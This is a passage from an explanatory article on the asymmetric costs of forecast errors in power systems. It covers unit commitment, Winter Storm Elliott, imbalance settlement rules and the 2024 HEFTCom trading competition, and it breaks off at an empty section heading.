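The simplest way to allow for asymmetric costs is to add a constant to a conventional forecast. Granger recommended this as useful, though not optimal, in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (2001, first published in 1969). He also proved that if the cost function is symmetric, the best constant is zero under fairly general conditions. Gneiting explains that one such condition is a symmetric predictive distribution with a single peak. The mean is then the best forecast for any symmetric cost that rises with the size of the error, not only squared error.

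A constant margin is optimal for normally distributed outturns only if the uncertainty is constant. Christoffersen and Diebold showed that the best margin changes with the variance. Suppose half of all hours are settled, with a standard deviation of 5 MW, and half are unsettled, with a standard deviation of 35 MW. At prices of 50 and 10, the best margins are 4.8 MW and 33.9 MW, which average 19.3 MW. The table shows the expected cost per hour of three policies.

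| Hours | No margin | Fixed margin of 19.3 MW | Margin of 0.967 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 120 | 193 | 75 |
| Unsettled | 838 | 576 | 525 |
| Average | 479 | 385 | 300 |

The fixed margin captures about half of the possible saving. In settled hours it is worse than no margin, because it gives up 19 MW to guard against shortfalls that would rarely exceed 10 MW. Christoffersen and Diebold found more generally that when uncertainty is low enough, the plain mean beats a margin that is right for average conditions.

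This may be why several studies got better results by training a model on the asymmetric loss than by correcting a conventional forecast afterwards. In Dress and colleagues' study, when overestimating a car's price cost twice as much as underestimating it, the best model trained this way cut costs by about 8% compared with the best conventional model. It also did better than reducing every forecast by a fixed percentage. Fatemi compared the two methods on solar forecasts and found that direct training led to lower error costs, and that under LinEx loss its advantage grew as the asymmetry increased. Under the piecewise linear cost function, the uncorrected forecast cost more than having no forecast. *Minimizing asymmetric loss in medium-term wind power forecasting* (Croonenbroeck and Stadtmann, 2015) fitted a model to an asymmetric financial loss and reported large gains in profit over two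 leading models.

### When the assumptions fail

The newsvendor rule requires prices for both errors, but a wind farm operator usually has to commit before learning them. If the prices are unrelated to the farm's output, the operator can use their expected values. Often they are related, because neighbouring wind farms tend to fall short together and a general shortage pushes up the price. The operator then needs the average shortfall price in the hours when the farm would be short. If that average is 90 instead of 50, the quantile is 10/100 and the best commitment is 74.4 MW. In a power market, imbalance prices replace a and b, and the settlement rules determine how they move.

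Costs also vary between places and years. Wang, Millstein and colleagues (2022), in *The cost of day-ahead solar forecasting errors in the United States*, found that errors cost more on average in California and New England than in regions with less solar power. But the cost was similar in California and New England, even though California had more solar power. A price ratio from one region may therefore be wrong for another, as may a guess based on how much solar power a grid has.

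Errors in the predictive distribution also raise the cost. If the farm's operator believes the standard deviation is 20 MW when it is really 10 MW, it will commit 80.7 MW and pay 200 an hour instead of the minimum of 150. If it believes the standard deviation is 10 MW when it is really 20 MW, it will commit 90.3 MW and pay 340 instead of the minimum of 300. Both mistakes still cost less than committing the mean.

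The shape of the distribution matters most when one error costs far more than the other. If shortfalls cost 99 times as much as surpluses, the farm needs the 1% quantile, and a year of noon forecasts contains only three or four outturns that low. A fitted normal curve can supply the estimate, but it may be wrong in the tail. IBM's *A Multi-scale, Multi-Model, Machine-Learning Solar Forecasting Technology* (2017), a report on a US solar forecasting project, describes estimating the error distribution from the errors themselves, without assuming that it was normal. It also notes that a positive skew means a long tail of over-forecasts, which leave a farm with the more expensive shortfalls.

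The rule applies to a single quantity. Suppose a company owns two wind farms with independent outputs, each with the same normal distribution as before. Applying the rule to each farm gives a total commitment of 161.3 MW. But if the company pays only for the error in its total output, a surplus at one farm can offset a shortfall at the other. The total has a standard deviation of 28.3 MW, less than the 40 MW sum of the two farms' standard deviations, so the best commitment is 172.6 MW. Its expected cost is 424 an hour, compared with 454 for the sum of the separate commitments.

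Many operating decisions involve more than choosing a single quantity. A power station is either on or off, and a battery that discharges at five o'clock has less energy left at six. No fixed quantile suits all these decisions or every user of the same forecast. Granger therefore concluded that forecasters generally need to provide the whole predictive distribution, so that each user can calculate the best forecast for their own costs.

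### Shaded and badly calibrated forecasts

Shading a forecast means deliberately moving it away from the mean because one error costs more than the other. A badly calibrated forecast can have the same bias, but it comes from a predictive distribution whose probabilities don't match how often events happen.

Two forecasters might publish 80.7 MW for the same hour for different reasons. One thinks the mean is 100 MW and has shaded the forecast to the 1/6 quantile, while the other mistakenly thinks the mean is 80.7 MW. As long as the prices are 50 and 10, both forecasts lead to the same cost. If the two prices become equal, the first forecaster will publish 100 MW and the second will still publish 80.7 MW. If the second instead learns the original prices and shades as well, the forecast falls to 61.3 MW and the cost rises from 300 to 399 an hour.

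Granger's 1999 paper gives a test for whether a biased forecast is optimal. The test uses the slope of the cost curve at each hour's error, which at the example prices is +50 for an over-forecast and −10 for an under-forecast. If the forecast is optimal, these slopes average zero, which happens when one hour in six is an over-forecast. They also average zero within any group of hours that the forecaster could have identified in advance.

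The requirement to check separate groups is important because the overall rate can hide differences between them. With the fixed margin of 19.3 MW, almost none of the settled hours are over-forecasts, compared with 29% of the unsettled ones. Across all hours, the rate is about 14.5%, which is close enough to 16.7% that the margin looks about right.

This check works only if whoever does it knows the cost function. Zellner considered what one can learn from the errors alone, using a survey in which almost all forecasters had underestimated inflation and most had overestimated economic growth. If these forecasters had LinEx costs and shaded optimally, one could estimate their asymmetry as α = −2 × average error / variance. For example, an average error of −10 MW with a variance of 400 MW² would give α = 0.05 per MW. But irrational forecasting or an unusual period could also produce the same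 average error, and Zellner concluded that one could not tell from past errors alone which explanation was right.

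## Dispatch: scheduling power stations on a forecast

Grid operators decide a day or so ahead which power stations to start and when (unit commitment). Closer to delivery, they decide how much each running station should generate (economic dispatch). A forecast error at the commitment stage costs money because dispatch can use only stations that are already running or can start quickly.

### Commitment and dispatch

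In unit commitment, the operator makes two choices for every station in every hour. One is whether the station is on or off, and the other is its output if it is on. The operator looks for the schedule with the lowest total of

start-up costs + costs of keeping stations running + fuel costs

The total output must equal the forecast net demand in each hour. Each running station must stay between its minimum and maximum output, and there is a limit to how fast it can change its output. Many stations must also stay on for several hours after starting, or off for several hours after stopping.

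When the actual net demand becomes clear, the operator corrects the schedule as cheaply as it can. *Value-Oriented Forecast Combinations for Unit Commitment* writes this second problem as minimising

Σ (c⁺ × r⁺ + c⁻ × r⁻) + Σ (c_shed × l)

Here r⁺ is the extra output from a station, r⁻ is a reduction in its output, and l is the load that the operator sheds at a given place. Each has its own price. The corrected schedule has to meet the actual net demand, less any load shed, without overloading the power lines. The stations that are on can raise or lower their output only so far, whatever the price.

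### One error in each direction

Suppose a small grid needs 1,000 MW for one hour in the evening. It has plenty of slow stations, which can each generate between 50 and 100 MW. Starting one and running it for the hour costs 1,000, plus 40 per MWh for fuel. It also has 200 MW of gas turbines, which start within minutes but cost 100 per MWh. If the stations and turbines together can't meet demand, the operator sheds load at a cost of 5,000 per MWh.

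With a perfect forecast, the operator starts ten slow stations and pays 10,000 + 40,000 = 50,000. The table shows the extra cost if the forecast is wrong and demand is still 1,000 MW.

| Demand forecast (MW) | Slow stations started | Output from turbines (MW) | Load shed (MW) | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 7 | 200 | 100 | 505,000 |
| 800 | 8 | 200 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 900 | 9 | 100 | 0 | 5,000 |
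| 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,100 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1,200 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |

If the forecast is 100 MW too low, the turbines supply the last 100 MW at 100 per MWh. A tenth slow station would have supplied it at 50 per MWh, including start-up and running costs, so the error costs 50 per MWh. If the forecast is 100 MW too high, the operator pays 1,000 for an eleventh station that it didn't need, or 10 per MWh. The earlier examples used these prices, 50 for a shortage and 10 for a surplus.

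A real operator has more ways to deal with a shortage. It can turn up stations that are running below their maximum, start turbines, buy power from neighbouring grids and pay large customers to use less. It sheds load only when these run out. Much of this capacity is reserve, and using it to cover a forecast error adds to fuel costs and leaves less reserve to cover a breakdown.

Suppose a breakdown has already taken up 150 MW of the turbines when demand comes in 100 MW above forecast. The operator has only 50 MW of turbines left, so it has to shed 50 MW of demand. The error now costs 250,000 instead of 5,000. Blaming only the forecaster or only the broken power station would be misleading, since the grid could have coped with either problem alone.

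When the system has surplus generation, the operator turns stations down before resorting to curtailment. Most thermal stations burn more fuel per megawatt-hour at part load, and unnecessary starts wear out equipment.

For these reasons, operators usually prefer to over-forecast demand. S&P Global (2023) quotes Travis Kavulla, an executive at the power company NRG Energy, as saying that US grid operators typically overestimate demand because this commits more stations a day ahead. ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, confirmed that its day-ahead forecast is usually higher than actual demand. Kavulla added that an operator that underestimates demand can pass over slow-starting stations that would have been relatively cheap to use.

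Market prices may not show the full cost of running short of power, because average price differences leave out some of the costs of scarcity and unreliability. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* points out this gap, but it also guards against models that look safe simply because they over-forecast. It limits a model's average bias and separately tracks how often the model over-forecasts, since a model with a small average bias can still be too high on most days.

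### Kinks, steps and the time of day

The cost curve has a kink at zero error because operators use different equipment to correct a shortage and a surplus. It has another wherever one of these remedies reaches its limit. In the example, the turbines reach full output when the forecast is 200 MW too low. Each extra megawatt-hour of error costs 50 up to that point and 4,950 beyond it. The higher figure is the cost of shedding load minus the 50 that a slow station would have cost.

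On any given day, the curve can also have steps, because a station is either on or off. If the forecast is 50 MW too high, the operator starts an eleventh station and wastes 1,000, but a forecast 50 MW too low costs nothing because the cheapest plan still includes ten stations. Small over-forecasts of demand can therefore cost more than small under-forecasts, even on a grid where large shortages are far worse than large surpluses. The steps matter less on a large grid, and they tend to average out over many days.

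The curve also changes by the hour, since operators often have less flexible capacity to spare in the evening than in the morning.

### When a surplus costs more than a shortage

At four in the morning, the same small grid might need only 500 MW. Suppose the operator keeps ten slow stations running overnight because it needs all of them at breakfast time and they can't restart quickly. At their minimum of 50 MW each, they generate exactly 500 MW.

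If demand comes in 100 MW above forecast, the stations increase output at the same fuel cost as with a perfect forecast, so the error costs nothing. If demand comes in 100 MW below forecast, the stations can't reduce output and the operator must curtail 100 MW of wind. With a perfect forecast, it could have sold that power to a neighbouring grid the day before for, say, 30 per MWh, so the error costs that much. This is the reverse of the evening, when a shortage costs more than a surplus.

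Negative prices make a surplus even more expensive. The owner of a nuclear or coal station may pay to keep generating if shutting down and restarting would cost more. A wind farm that earns a subsidy for each megawatt-hour loses it when it stops generating, so its owner may want compensation for stopping. If the operator pays 20 per MWh to get rid of surplus power it could have sold for 30, the surplus costs 50 per MWh.

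Hydro stations with reservoirs reduce the cost of a shortage because they can raise their output within minutes. The main cost is that the same water can't be used later. If the water is worth 55 per MWh and hydro replaces the turbines in the evening example, covering a shortage costs only 5 per MWh more than using a slow station would have. A surplus costs up to 10, so the difference is small and a surplus can be the more expensive error.

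Hydro can correct an hour's forecast error cheaply while there is water to spare, but errors in the same direction for months can empty the reservoir. *How optimistic inflow forecasts distort dispatch, prices, and contracts* (2026) studies Brazil, where most electricity comes from hydro and operators need to forecast how much water will flow into the reservoirs. If these forecasts are too high, operators use the water too freely and start thermal stations too late. They then need more thermal power, some of it from the most expensive stations, and may also have to shed load. Across 2,000 simulations, the average operating cost over five years was about seven times as high under the optimistic policy as under the paper's comparison policy.

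British data suggest, but don't prove, that a surplus can be expensive. NESO's *June 2026 Monthly Balancing Cost Report* (2026) records that the operator issued warnings of tight supply on 24 and 26 June, during a heatwave. Total balancing costs on those days were £10.1 million and £6.0 million, and NESO classed neither day as high-cost. Several other days that month were high-cost, partly because of strong wind. But the totals include the cost of managing congested power lines, which strong wind also raises.

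### Cost curves from simulated dispatch

A researcher with a model of the grid can estimate these costs by simulation. Wang and Wu (2017), in *Improving economic values of day ahead load forecasts*, derived asymmetric penalties from the effect of demand errors on unit commitment. They also combined several forecasts, weighting each by its economic effect. Zhang, Wang and Hug, in *Cost-Oriented Load Forecasting*, criticised this approach for averaging the errors over 24 hours, and estimated a separate cost curve for each hour instead.

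Their small test grid of six generators and three batteries was a modified version of the IEEE 30-bus system, a standard network with 30 connection points. The calculation had three steps:

1. Schedule the generators using a forecast.
2. Adjust the generators and batteries to meet actual demand, shedding load if necessary, and record the total cost.
3. Subtract the cost of a schedule based on actual demand.

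Zhang and colleagues repeated this for each of the 10,000 simulated forecasts, which they had spread evenly to cover large errors as well as small ones. They then fitted a smooth curve to the costs for each hour and approximated it with straight segments, using more segments where the curve bent most. Finally, they rounded the corners where the segments met, because the usual training methods need a loss function whose slope doesn't jump.

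They trained a linear regression and a neural network on three years of demand data and tested them on a fourth. One version of each model minimised squared error, and three others minimised an estimate of cost. The "straight lines" version estimated cost with one line for over-forecasts and another for under-forecasts, and those lines could differ by hour. The "daily curve" version used one more detailed curve for the whole day, and the "hourly curves" version used a separate detailed curve for each hour.

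| Model and training loss | Average percentage error | Extra operating cost (%) | Over-forecasts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, squared error | 5.77 | 24.04 | 49.2 |
| Regression, straight lines | 6.04 | 23.57 | 54.9 |
| Regression, daily curve | 5.94 | 23.31 | 52.7 |
| Regression, hourly curves | 5.89 | 21.59 | 53.5 |
| Neural network, squared error | 5.36 | 22.27 | 51.5 |
| Neural network, straight lines | 5.75 | 21.89 | 58.4 |
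| Neural network, daily curve | 5.68 | 21.64 | 54.2 |
| Neural network, hourly curves | 5.49 | 19.21 | 54.3 |

Hourly curves reduced the extra cost, measured against the cost with perfect forecasts, by 10.19% for the regression and 13.74% for the neural network, although the average percentage error rose slightly in both cases. For the neural network, the whole operating bill fell by only 2.5%, from about 122% of the perfect-forecast cost to 119%.

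The cruder curves reduced the extra cost by only 2% to 3%. These were the straight lines, which could vary by hour, and the daily curve, which had a detailed shape but was the same for every hour. Most of the benefit seems to have come from combining a detailed shape with variation by hour.

Accuracy still mattered. The neural network trained on squared error had an extra cost of 22.27%, lower than that of the regression trained on straight lines or on the daily curve. The regression had a lower extra cost, 21.59%, only when it was trained on hourly curves. A forecaster with a weak model and a rough idea of the costs would therefore have done better to improve the model first.

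The over-forecast column suggests that under-forecasting cost only slightly more than over-forecasting on this network. Under the newsvendor rule, if under-forecasting demand costs five times as much as over-forecasting it, five forecasts in six should be too high. The straight-line versions over-forecast only 55% and 58% of the time, which corresponds to a cost ratio of about 1.2 to 1.4. Errors were more expensive from hour 15 to hour 19 than from hour 7 to hour 12, partly because the forecasts for the later hours were less accurate.

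The extra cost would probably be different on other grids. An average error below 6% raised costs by more than 20%, which is a large increase, and a network with six generators has few ways to correct a mistake. Zhang and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Ranaweera, Karady and Farmer that concluded that reducing forecast errors below 5% brought no noticeable economic benefit. The six-generator experiment also scheduled generators that were already online, so it is better evidence about dispatch than about the cost of starting too many or too few stations.

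### Solar forecasts with an assumed cost curve

A forecaster without a model of the grid can instead assume a cost curve and train the forecasting model to minimize that cost. Fatemi, Kuh and Fripp (2016) did this for solar forecasts in *Online and batch methods for solar radiation forecast under asymmetric cost functions*. They assumed that overestimating solar output usually costs an operator more than underestimating it, and tested LinEx loss and piecewise linear losses, of which LinLin is the simplest.

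Fatemi and colleagues trained some models on a batch of past data and others online, which means updating the model after each outturn. Their online method adapts a standard algorithm called least mean squares, which moves each of the model's weights in proportion to the latest error. To allow for asymmetric costs, the slope of the cost curve replaces the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the cost curve × input

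With LinLin prices of 50 and 10, the slope of the loss is +50 after an over-forecast and −10 after an under-forecast, so one over-forecast lowers the next forecast by as much as five under-forecasts raise it. The forecast stops drifting when there are five under-forecasts for each over-forecast. It is then at the 1/6 quantile, as the newsvendor rule prescribes. The model reaches this quantile without estimating a predictive distribution.

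Under LinEx loss, the correction also depends on the size of the error. If the asymmetry α is 0.05 per MW, a 20 MW over-forecast moves the forecast about 2.7 times as far as a 20 MW under-forecast. For errors of 100 MW, the ratio is about 150. The model therefore reacts strongly to dangerous over-forecasts, but one afternoon of very large ones could make it overcorrect unless the step size is small.

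As in Fatemi's later dissertation, training directly on the asymmetric loss led to lower costs than adding a bias afterwards. But the saving depends on the assumed costs. On a sunny spring day with low demand, a forecast that deliberately understates solar output could lead the operator to start power stations that then have to run at minimum output while the operator curtails solar farms.

*An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026) also uses an assumed LinLin penalty to compare finished forecasts. A gradient-boosting model had a lower penalty than a weighted combination of models, despite a higher RMSE. But the penalty treats each hour separately and leaves out storage, so it captures only part of what an error would cost in operation.

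### Winter Storm Elliott

In December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott brought extreme cold to much of the eastern United States. Demand was far above forecast on 23 and 24 December, and a record number of power stations failed at the same time. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which develops reliability standards for the grid, investigated the event.

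FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) compared peak demand on 23 and 24 December with forecasts that eight grid operators had made one to four days ahead. Only eight of the 64 forecasts were too high. The average error was 11.25% for the 23rd and 8.51% for the 24th, whereas many of the operators normally aim for about 3% or less.

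Most of the forecasting models used three years of past data, which contained few holiday weekends and none with such extreme cold. Operators expected the holiday to reduce demand, but it didn't. Many homes in the region have heat pumps, which need backup from electric resistance heaters in severe cold. Such a home can use four times as much power at −23°C as at freezing point. Some operators later corrected their demand forecasts for the actual temperatures and found that they were still wrong, so bad weather forecasts were only part of the problem.

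Waiting until the day itself didn't solve the problem either. At 11:45 a.m. on 23 December, PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., was underestimating its 6 p.m. demand by 7.87%, according to a presentation by Sotkiewicz. Fifteen minutes before the hour, the forecast was still 4.25% too low.

Two utilities, Santee Cooper in South Carolina and LG&E/KU in Kentucky, add a margin to their demand forecasts in case the forecasts are too low. Of the eight utilities, these two had the smallest errors on 24 December. The same margin could make their forecasts look worse on an ordinary day.

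Several operators in the Southeast shed a total of more than 5,400 MW of load at different times. This was the most that operators had ever deliberately shed in the Eastern Interconnection, the network that connects most of eastern North America. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) shed load for the first time in its history. According to FERC and NERC's *December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott Grid Operations* (2023), it did so for nearly eight hours in all and cut 3,000 MW at the worst point. Two Duke Energy companies in the Carolinas together cut over 1,900 MW for about three hours.

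Most of the shortage came from power station failures. At the worst moment, 90,500 MW of capacity was unexpectedly out of service across the Eastern Interconnection, mainly because of frozen equipment, mechanical and electrical faults, and a lack of fuel. TVA's plan for an extreme winter peak had allowed for 2,800 MW of unplanned outages. By 10:31 a.m. on 23 December it had lost 6,500 MW, 3,700 MW more than planned, and it began by shedding about 1,500 MW of load.

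The two causes are easier to separate in PJM's figures. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) gives a forecast of about 127,000 MW for 23 December and actual demand of about 136,000 MW. PJM had about 158,000 MW scheduled or available, so even with the forecast error of 9,000 MW, it would have had 22,000 MW to spare. But at one point the next day, 47,000 MW was out of service, about five times the forecast error. PJM's operators had an hour's notice or less for 92% of the outages. They used emergency measures and cut most exports, but never had to shed load.

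In Kentucky, LG&E/KU shed more than 300 MW of load on the evening of 23 December. PJM had stopped sending it 400 MW that afternoon, and TVA supplied the same amount instead but soon needed the power itself. The Kentucky Public Service Commission (2023) listed the causes of the blackouts as unavailable power stations, reduced output from others, curtailed imports and the withdrawal of shared capacity, but did not include the demand forecast.

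The under-forecasts may still have contributed to some of the failures. FERC and NERC found that the owners of many gas-fired stations had not arranged fuel in advance, and that by the time operators called on the stations, there was no gas to buy. A higher demand forecast might have led operators to commit some of these stations earlier, while their owners could still find fuel.

A grid operator that has underestimated demand can normally import power, which limits the cost of the error. During Winter Storm Elliott, neighbouring operators had also underestimated demand and lost power stations to the same cold, so many of them had no power to sell. A cost curve that assumes imports are available would greatly underestimate the cost of such an error.

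Average accuracy scores are a poor guide to this risk. Alison Silverstein, a consultant who has worked for FERC and the Texas regulator, told S&P Global that "what matters is not the mean but the misses". Cost curves based on simulations of ordinary days have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues' curves cover errors of up to 10%, which is less than the average error for 23 December.

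## Trading: how settlement rules price the two errors

Grid operators charge the cost of correcting forecast errors to the companies whose schedules were wrong. European Union law makes everyone who buys or sells electricity financially responsible for their own imbalances unless they delegate that responsibility to a third party, according to the Danish energy minister's answer to a question from parliament (Klima-, Energi- og Forsyningsministeriet, *Svar på KEF alm. del*, 2025). A company that takes on this risk for a wind farm often charges a fee.

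The settlement rules determine what each error costs. Under two-price settlement, a company pays one price for a shortfall and receives a lower one for a surplus, while single-price settlement applies the same price to both. A seller may need to make quite different offers under the two systems, even with the same forecast.

### Two-price settlement

Suppose the day-ahead price is 60 per MWh, and a wind farm pays 80 for each MWh of shortfall and receives 50 for each MWh of surplus. The farm sells 100 MWh day-ahead and produces 80. It receives 6,000 for the sale and pays 1,600 for the missing 20 MWh, which leaves 4,400. With a perfect forecast it would have sold 80 MWh for 4,800, so the error cost 400, or 20 per MWh. If it produces 120 MWh instead, it receives 6,000 plus 1,000 for the surplus. With a perfect forecast it would have received 7,200, so this error cost 200, or 10 per MWh.

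The newsvendor rule then gives the best offer as the quantile at 10 / (20 + 10), or 1/3. In terms of the prices themselves, this is

(day-ahead price − surplus price) / (shortfall price − surplus price)

The best quantile therefore depends on where the day-ahead price lies between the other two. If the day-ahead price were 75 and the others stayed the same, a shortfall would cost 5 per MWh and a surplus 25. The best offer would rise to the 5/6 quantile, so the farm would do best to sell more than it expects to produce.

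For a farm with normally distributed output, a mean of 100 MWh and a standard deviation of 20, the 1/3 quantile is 91.4 MWh. Offering that amount instead of the mean cuts the expected cost of errors from 239 to 218 an hour. The saving is 9% of the error cost but less than 0.4% of the farm's revenue, because most of that revenue comes from the day-ahead sale.

In many two-price systems, the penalty applies only to errors that add to the imbalance of the whole system. If the system is short, a farm that is also short pays the higher price, while a farm with a surplus receives the day-ahead price. The prices in the newsvendor formula are then averages over hours with and without a penalty. A shortfall price of 80 could be the average of 100 in half of all hours and 60 in the other half.

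### A wind farm in the Dutch market

Pinson, Juban and Kariniotakis (2006), in *On the Quality and Value of Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Generation*, tested this approach on a year of real prices. They used forecasts and measured output from a Danish wind farm to simulate selling its power in the Netherlands throughout 2002. Sellers there had to submit their offers for the whole of the next day by 10:30 a.m., so the simulation used forecasts made at 10 a.m., covering the period 14 to 38 hours ahead. Because the day-ahead market traded whole hours but the grid operator settled imbalances every 15 minutes, they split each hourly sale into four equal parts.

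They took single-number forecasts from three European research centres and used past forecast errors to estimate a predictive distribution for each. Each distribution consisted of nine intervals, the narrowest meant to contain the outturn 10% of the time and the widest 90%. They then compared offering the single-number forecast with offering the amount that had the highest expected revenue, given the predictive distribution and the average penalties for that quarter of the year.

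Over the year, surpluses cost an average of €10.93 per MWh and shortfalls €4.03, compared with an average day-ahead price of €29.99. At those averages, the newsvendor rule gives the 73% quantile, so the farm should have sold more than it expected to produce.

Using the predictive distributions raised revenue by 5 to 6 percentage points, from roughly 85% to 90% of what perfect forecasts would have earned. It cut the cost of imbalances by about a third, even though the imbalances grew. For one of the three forecasts, surpluses fell from 24% of the farm's output to 16%, but shortfalls doubled from 23% to 46%. The total imbalance rose from 47% to 61%, so the offers would have scored 30% worse on MAE.

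The gain is probably larger than a real trader could have achieved, because Pinson and colleagues assumed that the trader knew each quarter's average penalties in advance. Surpluses cost far more than shortfalls in the first half of the year, but the two costs were similar in the second half. A trader who relied on the previous quarter's penalties would have oversold too much for a while. The simulation also assumed that the farm was too small to affect prices. If every Dutch wind farm had oversold, the system would have been short more often and shortfalls would have cost more.

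The farm still earned the most when it traded on the predictive distributions with the best statistical score. But revenue differed less among the three forecasts when the farm traded on the distributions than when it offered the single-number forecasts.

A follow-up, *Trading Wind Generation From Short-Term Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Power* (Pinson, Chevallier and Kariniotakis, 2007), turned the approach into a general method that also accounts for a producer's sensitivity to imbalance costs. In a year-long test on a wind farm in the Dutch market, the method again increased revenue.

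### Single-price settlement

Under single-price settlement, a farm can profit from a forecast error. Suppose the day-ahead price is 60 per MWh, and the imbalance price is 80 when the system is short and 50 when it is long. A farm that sells 100 MWh day-ahead and produces 80 has to buy the missing 20 at the imbalance price. If the system is short, the farm pays 80 per MWh and loses 400 compared with a perfect forecast. If the system is long, the farm pays 50 per MWh and gains 200.

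Let f be the amount sold, y the outturn, D the day-ahead price and S the imbalance price. The farm's revenue is

f × D + (y − f) × S = y × S + f × (D − S)

The farm chooses only f, which appears only in the last term. If the farm is too small to affect either price, each extra megawatt-hour it sells day-ahead changes its expected revenue by the expected spread, D − S. When the expected spread is positive, the farm should sell as much day-ahead as the rules allow. When it is negative, the farm should sell nothing day-ahead and take the imbalance price for all its output. When it is zero, all offers have the same expected revenue.

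With the prices above, the expected spread is zero if the system is short in one hour out of three. If it is short less often, overselling pays. This holds however uncertain the farm's output is, because the rule doesn't use any quantile of that output.

Forecast errors still cost money, because a wind farm tends to fall short when its neighbours do and the imbalance price is high. Suppose the day-ahead price is 65. In half of all hours the farm produces 80 MWh and the imbalance price is 80, and in the other half it produces 120 MWh and the imbalance price is 50. The expected spread is zero.

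| Amount sold (MWh) | Revenue in a low-wind hour | Revenue in a high-wind hour | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5,050 | 7,350 | 6,200 |
| 100 | 4,900 | 7,500 | 6,200 |
| 110 | 4,750 | 7,650 | 6,200 |

With a perfect forecast, the farm would have earned an average of 6,500 an hour, so the errors cost it 300 an hour. It can't recover any of this by raising or lowering its sales in every hour. It needs a better forecast, especially one that is right when other people's forecasts are wrong.

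In practice, several things stop traders from selling everything or nothing. Large positions are risky, regulators and grid operators may object, and a big enough imbalance moves the price against the company that caused it. Fees also matter. eSett's *Imbalance Settlement Agreement Appendix 1* (2026) sets an imbalance fee of €1.15 per MWh in Norway, Sweden and Finland for October 2026. (eSett is the company that settles imbalances for the Nordic grid operators.)

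A fee on errors in both directions brings the quantile back. If the fee is c, the best offer is the quantile at

1/2 + expected spread / (2c)

With a fee of €1.15 and an expected spread of €0.50, that is the 72% quantile. If the expected spread exceeds the fee in either direction, the formula gives a value above 1 or below 0, and the farm should again sell as much or as little as it can. Nordic imbalance prices often differ from day-ahead prices by much more than €1.15, so the fee alone does little to restrain a trader who can predict the spread.

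### The 2024 trading competition

*The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024* (Browell, van der Meer and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules and results of a competition in Great Britain, which has single-price settlement. The competition provides unusually good evidence on how forecast accuracy relates to trading revenue. Teams forecast and sold the combined output of the Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm and all the solar panels in the East of England, about 3.6 GW in total. Every morning from 19 February to 18 May 2024, they submitted forecasts and offers for each half-hour of the next day. The trades were simulated, but the organisers calculated each team's revenue from real prices and output. Sixty-six teams took part and 24 finished.

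A portfolio of that size would affect the imbalance price, so the organisers added a price effect. They compared past imbalance prices with the net imbalance of the whole system and found that each extra megawatt-hour of surplus went with a price about £0.07 lower. They therefore gave each team its own imbalance price of S − 0.07 × (y − f). A team's revenue for a half-hour was

f × D + (y − f) × S − 0.07 × (y − f)²

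A team with a surplus or shortfall of 100 MWh loses £700 through the last term.

To find the best offer, take the expected revenue and see how it changes with f. Selling one more megawatt-hour earns the expected spread, D − S. It also changes the expected penalty, at a rate of 0.14 × (f − mean output). The best offer is the one at which these are equal:

f = mean output + expected spread / 0.14

(Browell and colleagues define the spread the other way round, as the imbalance price minus the day-ahead price, so their formula has a minus sign.)

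Suppose a team expects to produce 600 MWh in a half-hour and expects the day-ahead price to be £7/MWh above the imbalance price. It should sell 7 / 0.14 = 50 MWh more than that, or 650 MWh. The extra 50 MWh earns an expected £350 from the spread and adds £175 to the expected penalty, for an expected net gain of £175.

The size of this shift depends only on prices. It is 50 MWh whether the standard deviation of output is 10 MWh or 200 MWh, whereas the margin under the newsvendor rule grows with the uncertainty.

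### Why squared error was the right loss

Under these rules, squared error is the correct loss function for the volume forecast. If the team's estimate of the spread is right, over- or under-forecasting by e costs 0.07 × e². The best volume forecast is therefore the mean, and a forecast with a lower RMSE earns more on average.

Someone who habitually lowered the volume forecast would lose money. If the standard deviation is 100 MWh, offering the 1/3 quantile of a normal distribution puts the offer 43 MWh below the mean. This adds about £130 to the expected penalty in each half-hour, on top of the £700 that the uncertainty already costs. The team should still sell more or less than it expects to produce when the spread justifies it, but it can calculate that adjustment separately.

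Pu, Fan and colleagues (2025), whose student team came third in the trading part of the competition, followed this reasoning in *A Hybrid Strategy for Aggregated Probabilistic Forecasting and Energy Trading in HEFTCom2024*. For trading, they trained a separate volume forecast on squared error, then added 7.14 times the expected spread, which is the same as dividing the spread by 0.14. They used the average spread for the same half-hour over the previous two months rather than trying to predict it from day to day.

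Pu and colleagues later compared several strategies over the competition period and over a longer test period, from February to August 2023.

| Strategy | Revenue, 2023 test (£m) | Revenue, competition period (£m) |
|---|---|---|
| Offer the median | 305.94 | 87.62 |
| Offer a forecast trained on squared error | 306.26 | 87.63 |
| The same, plus a shift for the average spread | 307.26 | 88.00 |
| A model trained directly on trading losses | 307.75 | 88.12 |

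Replacing the median with a forecast trained on squared error raised revenue by about £320,000 in the first period and £10,000 in the second. Squared error was the right loss, but the choice mattered little, evidently because the mean and median of the portfolio's output were close. Allowing for the average spread raised revenue more, by £1 million and £370,000. More complex models that forecast the spread from its recent values did worse than the simple average, apparently because they reacted to noise.

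The last row shows a limit to the case for squared error. A team has to forecast both the volume and the spread, and the two errors combine. The total loss is

0.07 × (volume error + spread error / 0.14)²

where each error is the forecast minus the actual value. Forecasting 50 MWh too much output costs £175 if the spread forecast is right. If the spread forecast is also £7 too high, the loss is £700. If it is £7 too low, the two mistakes cancel and the loss is zero. The loss is symmetric for each error on its own, but a model can still gain by learning which errors tend to occur together. Pu and colleagues trained a neural network to do this, and it earned 0.14% to 0.16% more than their competition strategy.

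The penalty is also a simplification because, as Browell and colleagues acknowledge, the real relationship between imbalances and prices is uncertain and non-linear. If a shortage raises the price more steeply than a surplus lowers it, a large seller's losses become asymmetric again.

### Forecasting rank and revenue

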